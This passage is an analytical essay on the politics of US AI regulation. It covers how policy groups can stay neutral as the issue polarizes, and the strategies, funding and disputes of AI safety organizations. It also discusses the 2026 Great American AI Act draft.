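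Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their campaign advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. The advertisements may not be the reason, since candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try them. Reason also suggests that Democrats gained little from the issue because Republicans had turned against data centers too. A better test would randomly choose which voters saw such advertisements, or survey the same voters before and after a local dispute over data centers began.

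Voters also decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won at least 39. These results show how voters felt about data centers when they weren't choosing between parties, but they reveal much less about views on frontier AI. In the August survey, 28 percent of people asked to explain their opposition mentioned the environment, and 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. A voter who wants to stop a data center because of its water use may have no opinion on whether OpenAI should have to report a serious incident.

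## Can a group stay neutral once an issue belongs to one party?

By late 2026, voters in both parties still agreed about much of AI policy, but their leaders' positions had diverged. Policy groups therefore had to prepare in case a vote on the frontier AI bill became a test of party loyalty. Whether a group can stay neutral then depends on what neutrality means, because a group can be neutral in intent, procedure, effect or reputation without being neutral in all four.

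### Four senses of neutrality

A group is neutral in intent if it isn't trying to help either party. It is neutral in procedure if it applies the same methods and standards to every bill, whoever wrote it, and shares the results with anyone who asks. It is neutral in effect if its work helps and harms the parties equally. It has a reputation for neutrality if people in both parties believe it is neutral.

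Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions when asking whether a government can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on inconsistent principles in AI ethics, John Rawls argued that no government could achieve neutrality of procedure, aim and effect together. He considered neutrality of effect impossible because schools, for example, inevitably influence which values flourish. The political theorist Alan Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, under which a state's policies accommodate rival ideas of the good life equally. For a policy group, the nearest equivalent is giving both parties' offices the same help.

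A group chooses its aims and procedures, but it has only partial control over its effects. If it finds that the frontier AI bill would cost developers little, that helps the bill's supporters, however carefully the group worked. It could also study questions whose answers might help the other side, but it can't choose the answers. Its reputation depends on officials and voters, who can't observe its intentions. Procedural neutrality is the easiest kind to demonstrate, because outsiders can compare how a group handled each party's bill.

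### When the parties move and the group does not

Suppose positions on AI policy run from 0 (no rules) to 10 (strict rules), with one party at 4 and the other at 6. A policy group studies the evidence and recommends 5, one point from each party. The parties then move to 1 and 7. The group has learned nothing new, so it still recommends 5, but it is now 2 points from the strict party and 4 from the lenient one.

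Someone who wanted the group to stay neutral could give it any of these instructions:

| Instruction | New recommendation | Distance from lenient party | Distance from strict party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep your position** | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Stay at the midpoint** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Say nothing** | None | None to measure | None to measure |

If the group keeps its position, it remains neutral in procedure, because it changes its advice only when the evidence changes. But officials in the lenient party may start to see it as an ally of their rivals. If the group moves to the midpoint between the parties, it is equally far from both, but its advice now depends on what politicians want. Either party could also shift that advice in its favor by becoming more extreme, since the midpoint moves half as far as the party does.

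Saying nothing avoids both problems but leaves the outcome to whichever party has more power. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a paper about chatbots, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) draw on political philosophy to argue that taking no position implicitly favors the stronger side. They also deny that the midpoint is neutral, because moderate views are political positions too.

Moving to the midpoint might not win back the lenient party. Suppose the current law is at 1, and each party votes for whichever option is closer to its own position. When the parties stood at 4 and 6, both would have voted for a bill at 5. After they move to 1 and 7, the strict party still supports that bill, but the lenient party opposes it because the current law is exactly what it wants. The lenient party would oppose a bill at 4, the new midpoint, for the same reason, so a group that moved there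 would weaken its recommendation and still have only one party's support.

### Have the parties moved unequally?

In the example, the lenient party moved three times as far as the strict one. Political scientists call this asymmetric polarization, a term that also covers cases where one party changes more in kind than the other. The best-known evidence for it comes from DW-NOMINATE, which scores members of Congress from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on how often they vote together. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology*, which criticizes this use of the scores, reports that over fifty years the average Democrat moved from -0.31 to -0.38, while the average Republican moved from 0.25 to 0.51, nearly four times as far.

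Good Authority's *Polarization is real and asymmetric* attributes most of the Democrats' small shift to the disappearance of conservative southern members. Northern Democrats had an average score of about -0.4 in the 1970s and still did when the article appeared. Republican senators, by contrast, could become relatively moderate without changing their positions. Even with his score as a freshman senator, Richard Lugar would have been the twelfth most moderate Republican in the 112th Congress (2011–12), because almost every new cohort of Republican senators was more conservative than he was.

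Other measures give different results. The political scientist L.J. Zigerell, in Good Authority's *Are Republicans really driving congressional polarization?*, cites scores based on campaign donations, which suggest that Democrats in Congress have moved left slightly more than Republicans have moved right since 1980. A third set of scores, by Michael Bailey, doesn't show Republicans moving further either.

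The measures disagree because each uses a different fixed point to compare legislators who served decades apart. DW-NOMINATE relies on assumptions about how legislators change during their careers. The donation scores use donors who gave to politicians in different periods, and Bailey's scores use positions that politicians took on the same question, such as a Supreme Court decision. Zigerell doesn't consider any of these techniques better than the others.

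Votes also depend on the agenda, and party leaders can deliberately choose bills that divide the parties. *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) avoids this problem by using surveys that asked House candidates the same core questions from 1996 to 2008. Individual legislators' views stayed fairly constant. Polarization grew because more extreme newcomers replaced moderates, and nearly all of this change was among Republicans. The parties diverged mostly on social issues, with little sign of growing differences over economic or foreign policy. The study covered only about 28 percent of the legislators who served in that period, but their voting records had polarized by almost the same amount as those of the whole House.

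Among voters, the pattern may be different again. A Pew Research Center report, discussed in Brookings' *Asymmetrical polarization undermined?*, found that between 1994 and 2014 Democrats shifted more toward consistently liberal views than Republicans did toward consistently conservative ones. This was partly because the whole country had moved left on same-sex relations and immigration. Republicans moved more sharply in the last decade of that period. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, adds that Republicans in Congress may have moved further partly because they started from a Nixon-era Congress that was well to the left.

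### Parties that differ in kind

In *Asymmetric Politics* (2016), the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins argue that the Republican Party is the vehicle of an ideological movement, while the Democratic Party is a coalition of social groups, each with its own policy demands. If they are right, a neutral adviser can't give both parties the same briefing and expect it to be equally useful. Democratic officials may want to know what a frontier AI bill would do for workers or consumers, while Republicans may want to know whether it expands the government.

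Their sequel, *Polarized by Degrees* (2024), is more troubling for technocratic groups. Grossmann and Hopkins argue that Democrats have become the party of highly educated people who want credentialed experts to make policy, and Republicans the party of white voters without college degrees, who increasingly distrust scientists, universities and nonprofits. Liberals offer complex proposals in one policy area after another, while conservatives are suspicious of letting experts govern. As a result, policy knowledge has become tied to the Democratic Party, leaving "believably nonpartisan expertise now in short supply."

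A Republican official might therefore associate an AI institute with Democrats before it recommends anything, because it is a nonprofit full of people with advanced degrees. Moving its recommendation from 5 to 4 wouldn't change that. Hiring people whom Republicans already trust might help, and so might citing research from outside the left-leaning think tanks that mostly cite one another. The shortage of believable neutral experts could make a group more valuable if it came to be seen as neutral, but it also suggests that this is difficult to achieve.

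None of this research shows how the parties will divide over AI. DW-NOMINATE summarizes votes on every kind of bill, and very few of those votes have concerned AI. The study of House candidates found growing differences on social issues but not on economic ones, and AI could follow either pattern. Grossmann and Hopkins also report that Republicans increasingly distrust corporations, so a Republican who dislikes AI experts may still want strict rules for AI companies.

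Each party is also divided over AI, as Republicans were over preemption and data centers. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on an AI safety forum, drew comments about these divisions. Its author named Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans seriously worried about AI. Others argued over whether the left wants to suppress AI as dangerous or dismisses it as a scam. Senator Bernie Sanders has warned of extinction from AI, but a politician who thinks AI doesn't work has little reason to support a law against catastrophic misuse.

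An average can hide divisions like these. If half of a party's members stand at 1 and half at 7, the party's average is 4, although nobody holds that position. A group at 5 would be 4 points from one half and 2 points from the other, the same distances that separated the group from the two parties in the earlier example. The group could still work with part of each party, but it would need to know which members belonged to which faction.

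### The argument that neutrality was never possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible even in theory, because the ideal itself promotes particular values, such as tolerance and civility. If they are right, a group never had complete neutrality to lose when its issue became polarized. Nobody can confirm that a group is neutral, either, because the consequences of advice are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know an adviser's intentions.

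In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) finds value judgments even in technical work that seems far from politics. Evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist may accept a false hypothesis (a false positive) or reject a true one (a false negative). For any given test, demanding stronger evidence reduces false positives but increases false negatives. To decide how much evidence is enough, a scientist has to judge which mistake would be worse, and that depends on social and ethical values as well as facts.

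Douglas illustrates this with research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Scientists gave rats dioxin for two years, then examined slides of their livers for signs of cancer. Toxicologists who looked at the same slides disagreed about some of them. Recording a doubtful case as malignant risked overstating dioxin's danger, and recording it as benign risked understating it. Officials who saw only the final totals would not have known about these choices.

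An institute that tests AI models makes similar choices. Suppose it estimates from its results a 30 percent chance that a model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, the institute should warn Congress only when the chance is above 50 percent, so it stays quiet. If a missed danger is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, so it should warn. Two institutes could therefore agree about the evidence and still give opposite advice. If one party worries more about holding back industry and the other worries more about attacks, each institute will seem to share one party's priorities.

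The institute could instead report the 30 percent figure and let Congress decide. Douglas's *Values in Science* traces this idea to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them. Richard Rudner had already argued that scientists would still have to decide whether the evidence for the probability was good enough. Reporting a probability reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the institute must also decide which tests to run and whether a model that completes half of an attack has passed or failed.

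Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, thought that scientists should follow uniform rules of inference and ignore the wider consequences of being wrong. A uniform rule would at least treat both parties' bills alike. But someone has to choose the rule, and if new regulation requires proof of danger, a high standard of proof favors whoever wants no regulation. Douglas also objects that people rely on what scientists tell them, so scientists share responsibility for the predictable harm their mistakes cause.

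### What a group can still do

On Douglas's account, some groups can still be less biased than others. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, she distinguishes several meanings of "objective." A detached researcher doesn't let wishes take the place of evidence, a value-free researcher would keep all values out of the reasoning, and a value-neutral researcher takes a balanced position within the range of values people hold. Douglas rejects the value-free ideal but strongly defends detachment. A group that wants strict AI rules can still be detached if it reports evidence that a strict bill would achieve very little.

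The strongest defense of technocratic neutrality is that its practices limit how far a group's preferences can determine its findings. A group that publishes its methods, applies consistent standards and criticizes both sides still makes value judgments, but other people can check its work.

The institute with the 30 percent estimate could publish its reasoning, including its assumption that a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A senator who thinks it is only twice as bad could then redo the calculation. Her threshold for issuing a warning would be about 33 percent, so she would not issue one on the same evidence. She and the institute would still disagree, but she could use its research without accepting its values.

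Douglas calls a process procedurally objective if it gives the same result whoever carries it out, as when different people mark a multiple-choice test. She warns that the rules for such a process reflect the values of whoever wrote them, though they may also make those values easier to see. A policy group can similarly apply the same standards to both parties' bills. If it counts the cost of compliance when it assesses a Democratic bill, it should do so for a Republican bill too, even if someone can reasonably object to how it measures cost.

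Douglas also suggests detecting bias by looking at how an expert responds to new evidence over time. Values may legitimately affect how much evidence a group demands, but its conclusions should change as the evidence becomes stronger. If a group never changes its recommendation, whatever the tests find, either its values are extreme or it is ignoring evidence it dislikes, and a legislator has reason to distrust it in both cases.

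A group that tries to criticize both parties equally can mislead people. Suppose one party's bill contains five serious mistakes and the other's contains one. A group that reported one mistake in each would look balanced, but it would apply a weaker standard to the worse bill. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that presenting opposing views as equals can mislead people when one is less credible. Douglas rejects a balanced position when one end of the range is indefensible, and gives racist values as an example.

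Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose several ways for AI systems to approximate it. According to the summary in *Embracing Contradiction* of their tests on nine language models, refusing to answer political questions was completely safe but not very useful. Presenting several reasonable views was fair but risked giving people too much information. A policy group faces much the same trade-off if it says nothing about the frontier AI bill or answers every question with a long survey of opinions.

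These practices can keep a group's procedures neutral after an issue becomes partisan, but they can't make people believe in that neutrality. A senator who distrusts nonprofits may never read the institute's methods, though a committee aide who works with the institute every month may notice how it treats both parties' bills.

### Does attention make partisanship inevitable?

Some writers on AI safety forums expect AI to become partisan whatever policy groups do. They argue that as voters care more about an issue, politicians have more to gain by fighting over it. The United States has only two major parties, and their candidates must first win over primary voters, who tend to dislike compromise. If this is right, groups should try to keep AI out of the headlines and pass bills while few voters are watching.

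*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* places more responsibility on groups. It describes support from both parties as unstable, something opponents will try to destroy and advocates must work continuously to maintain. The essay compares AI safety advocates to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People start to wonder how serious the threat can be, and anyone who dislikes her views on zoning has a reason to ignore her. The essay recommends that safety organizations be formally nonpartisan and seek champions on both the left and the right, and that their public figures keep quiet about unrelated causes.

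Climate change is the essay's main evidence. Advocates presented it as a threat to everyone's children, but it became partisan anyway. The essay attributes this to industries that stood to lose money and spent decades portraying climate policy as a left-wing cause, to proposed solutions that resembled what the left already wanted, and to activists who confirmed Republicans' suspicions by taking up many other causes. Of these three factors, activists fully controlled only their own behavior. The essay doesn't show how much less partisan the issue would have become if they had been more disciplined, and industry might have made it partisan regardless.

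Opposition to data centers grew in 2026 without dividing the parties' voters further. This counts against the strongest version of the inevitability claim, because it shows that greater attention doesn't always lead to partisanship, at least over a few months. Partisanship also varies by country. One commenter on the essay points out that nearly half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favored climate action. But Britain has more than two significant parties, so this doesn't refute an argument about the American system.

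Idaho's unanimous 2019 vote on risk assessment software suggests that advocates can prevent a partisan fight by how they design and describe a bill. But few voters were paying attention to AI then, so the vote is weak evidence about what happens once an issue becomes prominent, which is the subject of the forum writers' claim.

Even if partisanship is inevitable, its timing could matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that the frontier AI bill has a 20 percent chance of passing in each year that both parties remain open to it, and a 5 percent chance in each year after it becomes partisan. If the bill becomes partisan after one year, it has about a 31 percent chance of passing within four years. If groups can delay that until after the third year, the chance rises to about 51 percent. Delay would help less if the bill's supporters expected to control Congress and the presidency soon, since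 they might then be able to pass it without the other party.

Any policy group would find it difficult to keep AI out of public debate, because developers release new products, accidents make the news, and candidates talk about data centers. Avoiding publicity would also deprive advocates of the public pressure that can persuade a reluctant legislator to vote for a bill. A group has much more control over its own hiring, public statements and endorsements.

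The essay tells safety organizations to make no endorsements, "except for perhaps AI-safety-related ones." But a group that endorses a candidate because of AI safety could still lose the trust of the other candidate's supporters, as *Nature* did when it endorsed Biden. The exception would therefore allow some of the conduct most likely to make a group, and perhaps its cause, look partisan.

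## How have AI safety organizations divided?

Organizations that fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about whom they need to persuade. Some advise officials, some lobby both parties, some try to rouse the public, and a few speak mainly to one political camp. They argued openly about these choices in 2025, when the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, ran out of money. They argued again in 2026, when a Republican and a Democrat in Congress offered federal rules for frontier AI in exchange for preempting state laws.

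### Who does what

| Approach | Examples | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Research advice** | RAND, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Analyzing policy for officials |
| **Lobbying both parties** | Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), AI Policy Network, Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund | Pressing congressional offices for particular measures |
| **Public campaigning** | ControlAI, PauseAI | Building public support for halting the most dangerous AI development |
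| **Speaking for one constituency** | Encode | Organizing young people |
| **Addressing one political camp** | Humans First, Public First Action's conservative project | Arguing for AI rules in that camp's language |

A group's legal form is a poor guide to its strategy. RAND is a 501(c)(3) and IAPS operates under another charity, while ARI and the CAIS Action Fund are 501(c)(4)s. But charities are free to try to change public opinion, and PauseAI US, which organizes protests and wants a treaty banning the most advanced AI until it is safe, is a 501(c)(3) like RAND.

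The three lobbying groups raise different issues with Congress. ARI covers both existing harms from AI and catastrophic risks, and it has its own policy researchers. A former Defense Department official leads lobbying for the AI Policy Network, which presents advanced AI as a national security problem. The CAIS Action Fund focuses on keeping advanced chips away from America's rivals.

The groups that campaign publicly also lobby. ControlAI has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and PauseAI US has held more than 100 meetings with policymakers alongside the work of its local groups.

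Humans First promotes what it calls an America First approach to AI and has held town halls in ten cities. It also employs Alex McCoy as its "Head of Left Coalition," according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, so it isn't simply a conservative group. Public First Action, better known for its part in elections, announced a $15 million project in July 2026 to raise support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. A group can speak to one camp without wanting that camp to win elections. If Democrats already favor stricter rules, a campaign aimed only at Republicans may be the best way to keep the issue bipartisan.

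### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) that asked Congress for much more than most safety groups did. Its main proposal was a licensing regime for advanced AI, with independent auditors, emergency powers and changes to liability law. It also backed smaller measures that seemed more likely to pass, such as whistleblower protections.

With a staff of about ten, the center held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Offices accepted its edits to three draft bills. It endorsed about a dozen bills and two candidates for Congress, including Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. None of this shows how much the center reduced the risk from AI, and a former employee admitted that nobody really knew.

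The center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. A former employee thought it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and never settled on a clear direction. Two founding members also left early. He also blamed funders for demanding more of advocacy groups than of research groups. The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a forum comment that funders had relied far too heavily on one person's loss of interest in the center, partly because they seemed to have no formal criteria for making grants. Both men had worked at the center, and the funders' reasons may have been different, so the closure doesn't show whether donors objected to open advocacy or only to the center's attempt at it.

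### Green-Lowe's case for moving money to advocacy

Green-Lowe made his case in a series of essays in the spring of 2025, while the center was still looking for funding. He wrote the first partly to raise money, as he acknowledges in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his summary of the series. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed.

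Green-Lowe (2025) bases his argument in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* on the incentives of AI companies. An executive who releases a model too early keeps much of the profit, while other people bear most of any harm. He argues that researchers already understand this problem well enough, and that solving it takes political effort. He would require companies to consult someone else before deploying a billion-dollar model. That could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a safety researcher legally protected from dismissal.

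He estimated that the center's own strict proposal would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. By his deliberately cautious estimate of the benefit, a law with a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion if each life were worth $1 million. That figure depends almost entirely on the 0.1 percent, which he supplied for illustration. Someone who thinks a law might make matters worse would need to subtract the chance of that.

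Green-Lowe also thought time was short. He estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not have produced working regulations until October 2027. If advocates first spent three years building that support, companies might not have to change their behavior until 2030. Waiting wouldn't help advocates avoid industry opposition either, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists, at least one of whom was sure to notice an AI safety bill.

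He accepted that advocates could tie AI safety to one party by accident, but he considered this easy to avoid. His advice was practical:

- Endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.
- Check that open letters don't insult either party before signing them.
- Hire people from whichever party the staff lacks, and ask them whether a draft sounds neutral.
- Train staff for about four hours each, so that they stop comparing AI with COVID or global warming at work.

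These rules would make a group bipartisan but not neutral. Green-Lowe also wanted every major lobbying organization to have a campaign finance arm that gave money to "AI safety champions." The experiments on trust give much less support for endorsing candidates than for recommending policies, and a donation could strike a candidate's rival much as an endorsement would, even if the group also gives to the other party.

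One of his readers doubted that partisan habits were the main danger. The reader argued that advocates before 2025 had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power. When the administration adopted some of them in its executive order, Republicans, in the reader's view, began to associate the ideas with Democrats and turned against them, though they had previously had no strong position on them.

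Green-Lowe replied that an executive order is by definition not bipartisan, and that pushing for one had been careless. He thought Republican opposition came mostly from a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. The Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks, but they were waiting for the Trump administration to take a position. The reader answered that executive action had seemed attractive because few people expected Congress to act soon. In any administration, a neutral adviser that helps only when both parties are ready to act may have to refuse the officials who can act now.

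### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Other advocates wanted to go beyond lobbying and organize the public. In September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that this would do more harm than good. He wrote that a movement needs simple, lasting demands, but useful AI policies keep changing with the technology. For example, rules that apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation become less useful if developers start to improve models by other means. Experts can drop such a rule quickly, but people who have marched for it may then feel betrayed.

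A movement also needs visible victories. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, and when the number falls they can move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see whether a law has reduced the risk of extinction. Leicht expected supporters to drift toward causes with clearer results and wider appeal, such as jobs, the environment or hostility to large companies. Politicians could then satisfy them with laws that did little about catastrophic risk.

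One reader thought Leicht was wrong about changing demands. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union won its referendum, and much of its coalition later regrouped around migration, blaming elites for thwarting Brexit. A movement to pause AI might survive the same way. The reader added that this would probably not produce good policy, which was Leicht's deeper worry.

Leicht's second argument is that donor-funded organizing can make public support less convincing to politicians. He attributes the Senate's rejection of the 2025 moratorium partly to senators' belief that opposition to it was genuine. A senator has little reason to care about the votes of 5,000 activists, but she does care what they may reveal about many other voters. If she learns that a donor paid to recruit and organize them, they reveal much less. Opponents could then dismiss even spontaneous support as astroturfing,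 the practice of disguising an organized campaign as a popular one.

Leicht also feared for the experts' reputation. Research on other causes suggests that a radical group can help moderates if people see the two as clearly separate. In AI safety, the same donors may fund the protesters and the policy institutes, so a foolish speech at a rally could damage an institute that had nothing to do with it. He preferred narrow organizations that speak for a particular group of people, such as Encode, which had paired its identity as a youth organization with support for legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

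Leicht didn't think that expert groups could avoid the problem just by telling each party what it wants to hear. In *Political Strategy*, the index of his essays, he writes that obvious political opportunism can hurt frontier AI policy with both parties. Suppose a group praises strict federal oversight while Democrats are in power, then says after an election that its real interest was always competition with China. Republican staff can look up its earlier statements, and both they and the group's former Democratic allies may conclude that its advice depends on who is in power.

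### What movement builders answered

John Sherman, a video producer who now campaigns on AI risk, objected that no small circle of experts should decide who gets to discuss a threat to everyone's children. Leicht replied that he did not object to people taking up the issue themselves, only to building such engagement strategically. This position is narrower than his title implies, but it would still rule out most organizing, which usually takes money and planning.

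McCoy's objection, he told Transformer, was that AI safety will never match the industry's money, so it has to ally with people who can supply votes and pressure. Those people will come to protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. McCoy attributes all these problems to a few unaccountable executives concentrating power in their companies. He argued that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organize will shape the legislation.

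Both sides can draw on public opinion. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. A movement focused only on extinction risk would therefore probably stay small. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. But if most members of a larger coalition joined for other reasons, they might bargain away its demands on extinction risk first, as Leicht predicted.

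Sherman's career shows how an outspoken campaigner can embarrass an institution. CAIS hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

A more serious case followed in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism produced little violence against oil executives. One arrest can't show whether organizing makes such attacks more or less likely,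 but the attack gave PauseAI's opponents an incident to cite whenever the group asked for a meeting.

Confrontation can also help a cause. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, cites the British group Insulate Britain. The group blocked major roads, which most people disliked, but according to Social Change Lab's research, it made home insulation a much more prominent issue. More moderate groups then won changes in policy. Rogers also warns that violence can taint a whole movement.

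Staying out of public view can also create distrust. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community already looked to outsiders as if it were seeking power, because it raised large sums, sought influence in governments and favored its own supporters for jobs. People tend to resist apparent power-seeking, whatever the motives. Ngo recommended putting more effort into informing the public, since this looks less like a bid for control. A private briefing may keep an institute's name out of the news, but a hostile journalist who finds out who funded it can report the secrecy as well.

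Movement builders disagree about partisanship. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US welcomes anyone who supports a pause, for whatever reason, and says the group must avoid "at all costs" the polarization that overtook climate change. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges organizers to go to unions, churches and town halls, and to movements with overlapping goals such as No Kings, which organized mass protests against Trump. Safety groups might find many volunteers in No Kings, but Republicans would have good reason to see the partnership as partisan.

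### Why donors find research easier to fund

A group's strategy also depends on who will pay for it. American tax law makes research cheaper to fund than lobbying, and many large donors have other reasons to prefer research. Private foundations may support a 501(c)(4) only for certain purposes and must supervise the grant more closely. Many donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have set aside for charity and deducted from their taxes, can't give to a 501(c)(4) at all, and neither can many corporate programs that match employees' gifts.

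Funders that are free to pay for advocacy may still avoid it to protect their reputations. Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, gave ARI $3 million in August 2024. The grant was unusual, and ARI may have been a safer choice because it works with both parties.

For an individual donor, the difference in cost can be large. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity in 2026 cannot deduct the first $25,000, because new rules exclude the portion of gifts up to 0.5 percent of income. Deducting the other $975,000 reduces the donor's federal tax by 35 percent of that amount, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750.

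The donor could instead give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), with no deduction, and be exactly as well off. The 501(c)(4) would get about a third less than the charity, so each dollar would have to do roughly 1.5 times as much good for the gifts to be equally worthwhile. A donor who thinks lobbying is twice as effective as research should choose lobbying despite the tax. State taxes or a gift of shares would change these figures.

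Smaller gifts may carry no tax penalty. If an engineer earns $3 million and gives $15,000, the whole gift falls within the 0.5 percent exclusion, so it costs the engineer $15,000 whichever kind of group receives it.

One writer claimed that funders neglected policy, having found only three grants for policy work among the 158 AI grants Coefficient Giving listed for 2025. A commenter replied that the writer had missed several grants of more than $1 million, including ones to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The writer accepted this but noted that the recipients all seemed to be charities. Another commenter objected that the real divide was between research and advocacy, whatever a group's legal form. Charities such as PauseAI US also campaign, and most of those that do were short of money too.

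Large funders spend much more on AI policy research than on lobbying and campaigning. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5 percent. He gave a plausible range of 1 to 15 percent because many donors don't publish their grants.

Some safety groups may have chosen technocratic neutrality because donors could deduct their donations and foundations could defend their grants, rather than because the strategy works. Similarly, when advocacy groups grow after a large donor takes an interest in politics, their growth may reflect the new funding rather than the effectiveness of advocacy.

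### The bipartisan bill that divided the field

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It closely resembled the hypothetical frontier AI bill, including the preemption clause, but had support from both parties. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The sponsors wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

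Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bargain in which the main federal duties would fall on companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| What safety groups would gain | What states would lose |
|---|---|
| Published plans for managing catastrophic risks | The power to regulate how companies develop AI models |
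| Independent audits every six months | |
| Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day | |
| $300 million over three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | |

States could still regulate how people use AI. The audit and transparency rules and the restriction on the states would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trahan and Obernolte argued that the country needed a single framework and that only a law written by both parties would last. Their draft met Green-Lowe's test of having sponsors from both parties. But industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it within days, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and the White House was already skeptical of strict requirements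 for companies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was among the opponents. It objected mainly that developing a model can't be neatly separated from using it. Developers choose the training data and safety techniques, so they are the ones who can fix a biased or dangerous model. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the preemption clause could therefore cancel a wide range of state laws that protect workers, children and consumers. For instance, if a state ordered a company to correct a discriminatory hiring model, the company might claim that the state was regulating development.

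The group also doubted that Congress would fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* describes states as having been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. When more than 200 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the clause, ARI publicized their letter in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, which warns that the industry would use such broad wording in court to challenge laws the sponsors had never meant to touch.

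ARI campaigned against preemption as well as analyzing it. By the day the draft appeared, ARI and its partners had spent a month collecting thousands of petitions against preemption from Massachusetts voters, and ARI had begun running advertisements in the state. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that ARI also held a press conference at which law professor Zephyr Teachout said the draft would forbid states to regulate AI development. Separately, the progressive group Demand Progress organized a letter from more than 130 organizations, including a large service workers' union, and announced it in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The signatories argued that the conflicting state laws the industry complained of had not materialized, and that three years was a long time to stop states from acting while AI was advancing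 so quickly.

Leicht thought the safety groups had made a mistake, and he admitted that he had liked the draft bill. He wrote in *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay, that the advertisements against Trahan barely mentioned the bill's safety rules. The advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. They didn't tell voters that the bill also required audits of the most powerful models.

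He inferred two bets behind the campaign. The first was that state laws and public concern would force Congress to offer the safety groups better terms later. The second was on the broad alliance that had defeated the 2025 moratorium. Unions, child safety groups and populists had joined it to protect state laws, and most of them would never trade those laws for rules on catastrophic risk, so ARI might have lost them by accepting the deal.

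Whether the first bet was reasonable depends on how good the draft was. Suppose a group values a federal law without preemption at 100 and this draft at 60. If Congress were ready to pass the draft, the group should hold out only if it thinks the better law has more than a 60 percent chance of passing later, or an even higher chance if delay is dangerous. But if the group believes that losing the state laws would do more harm than the federal rules would do good, it should oppose the draft even if no better law ever passes. ARI's published objections fit this belief at least as well as they fit Leicht's account of a group waiting for a better deal.

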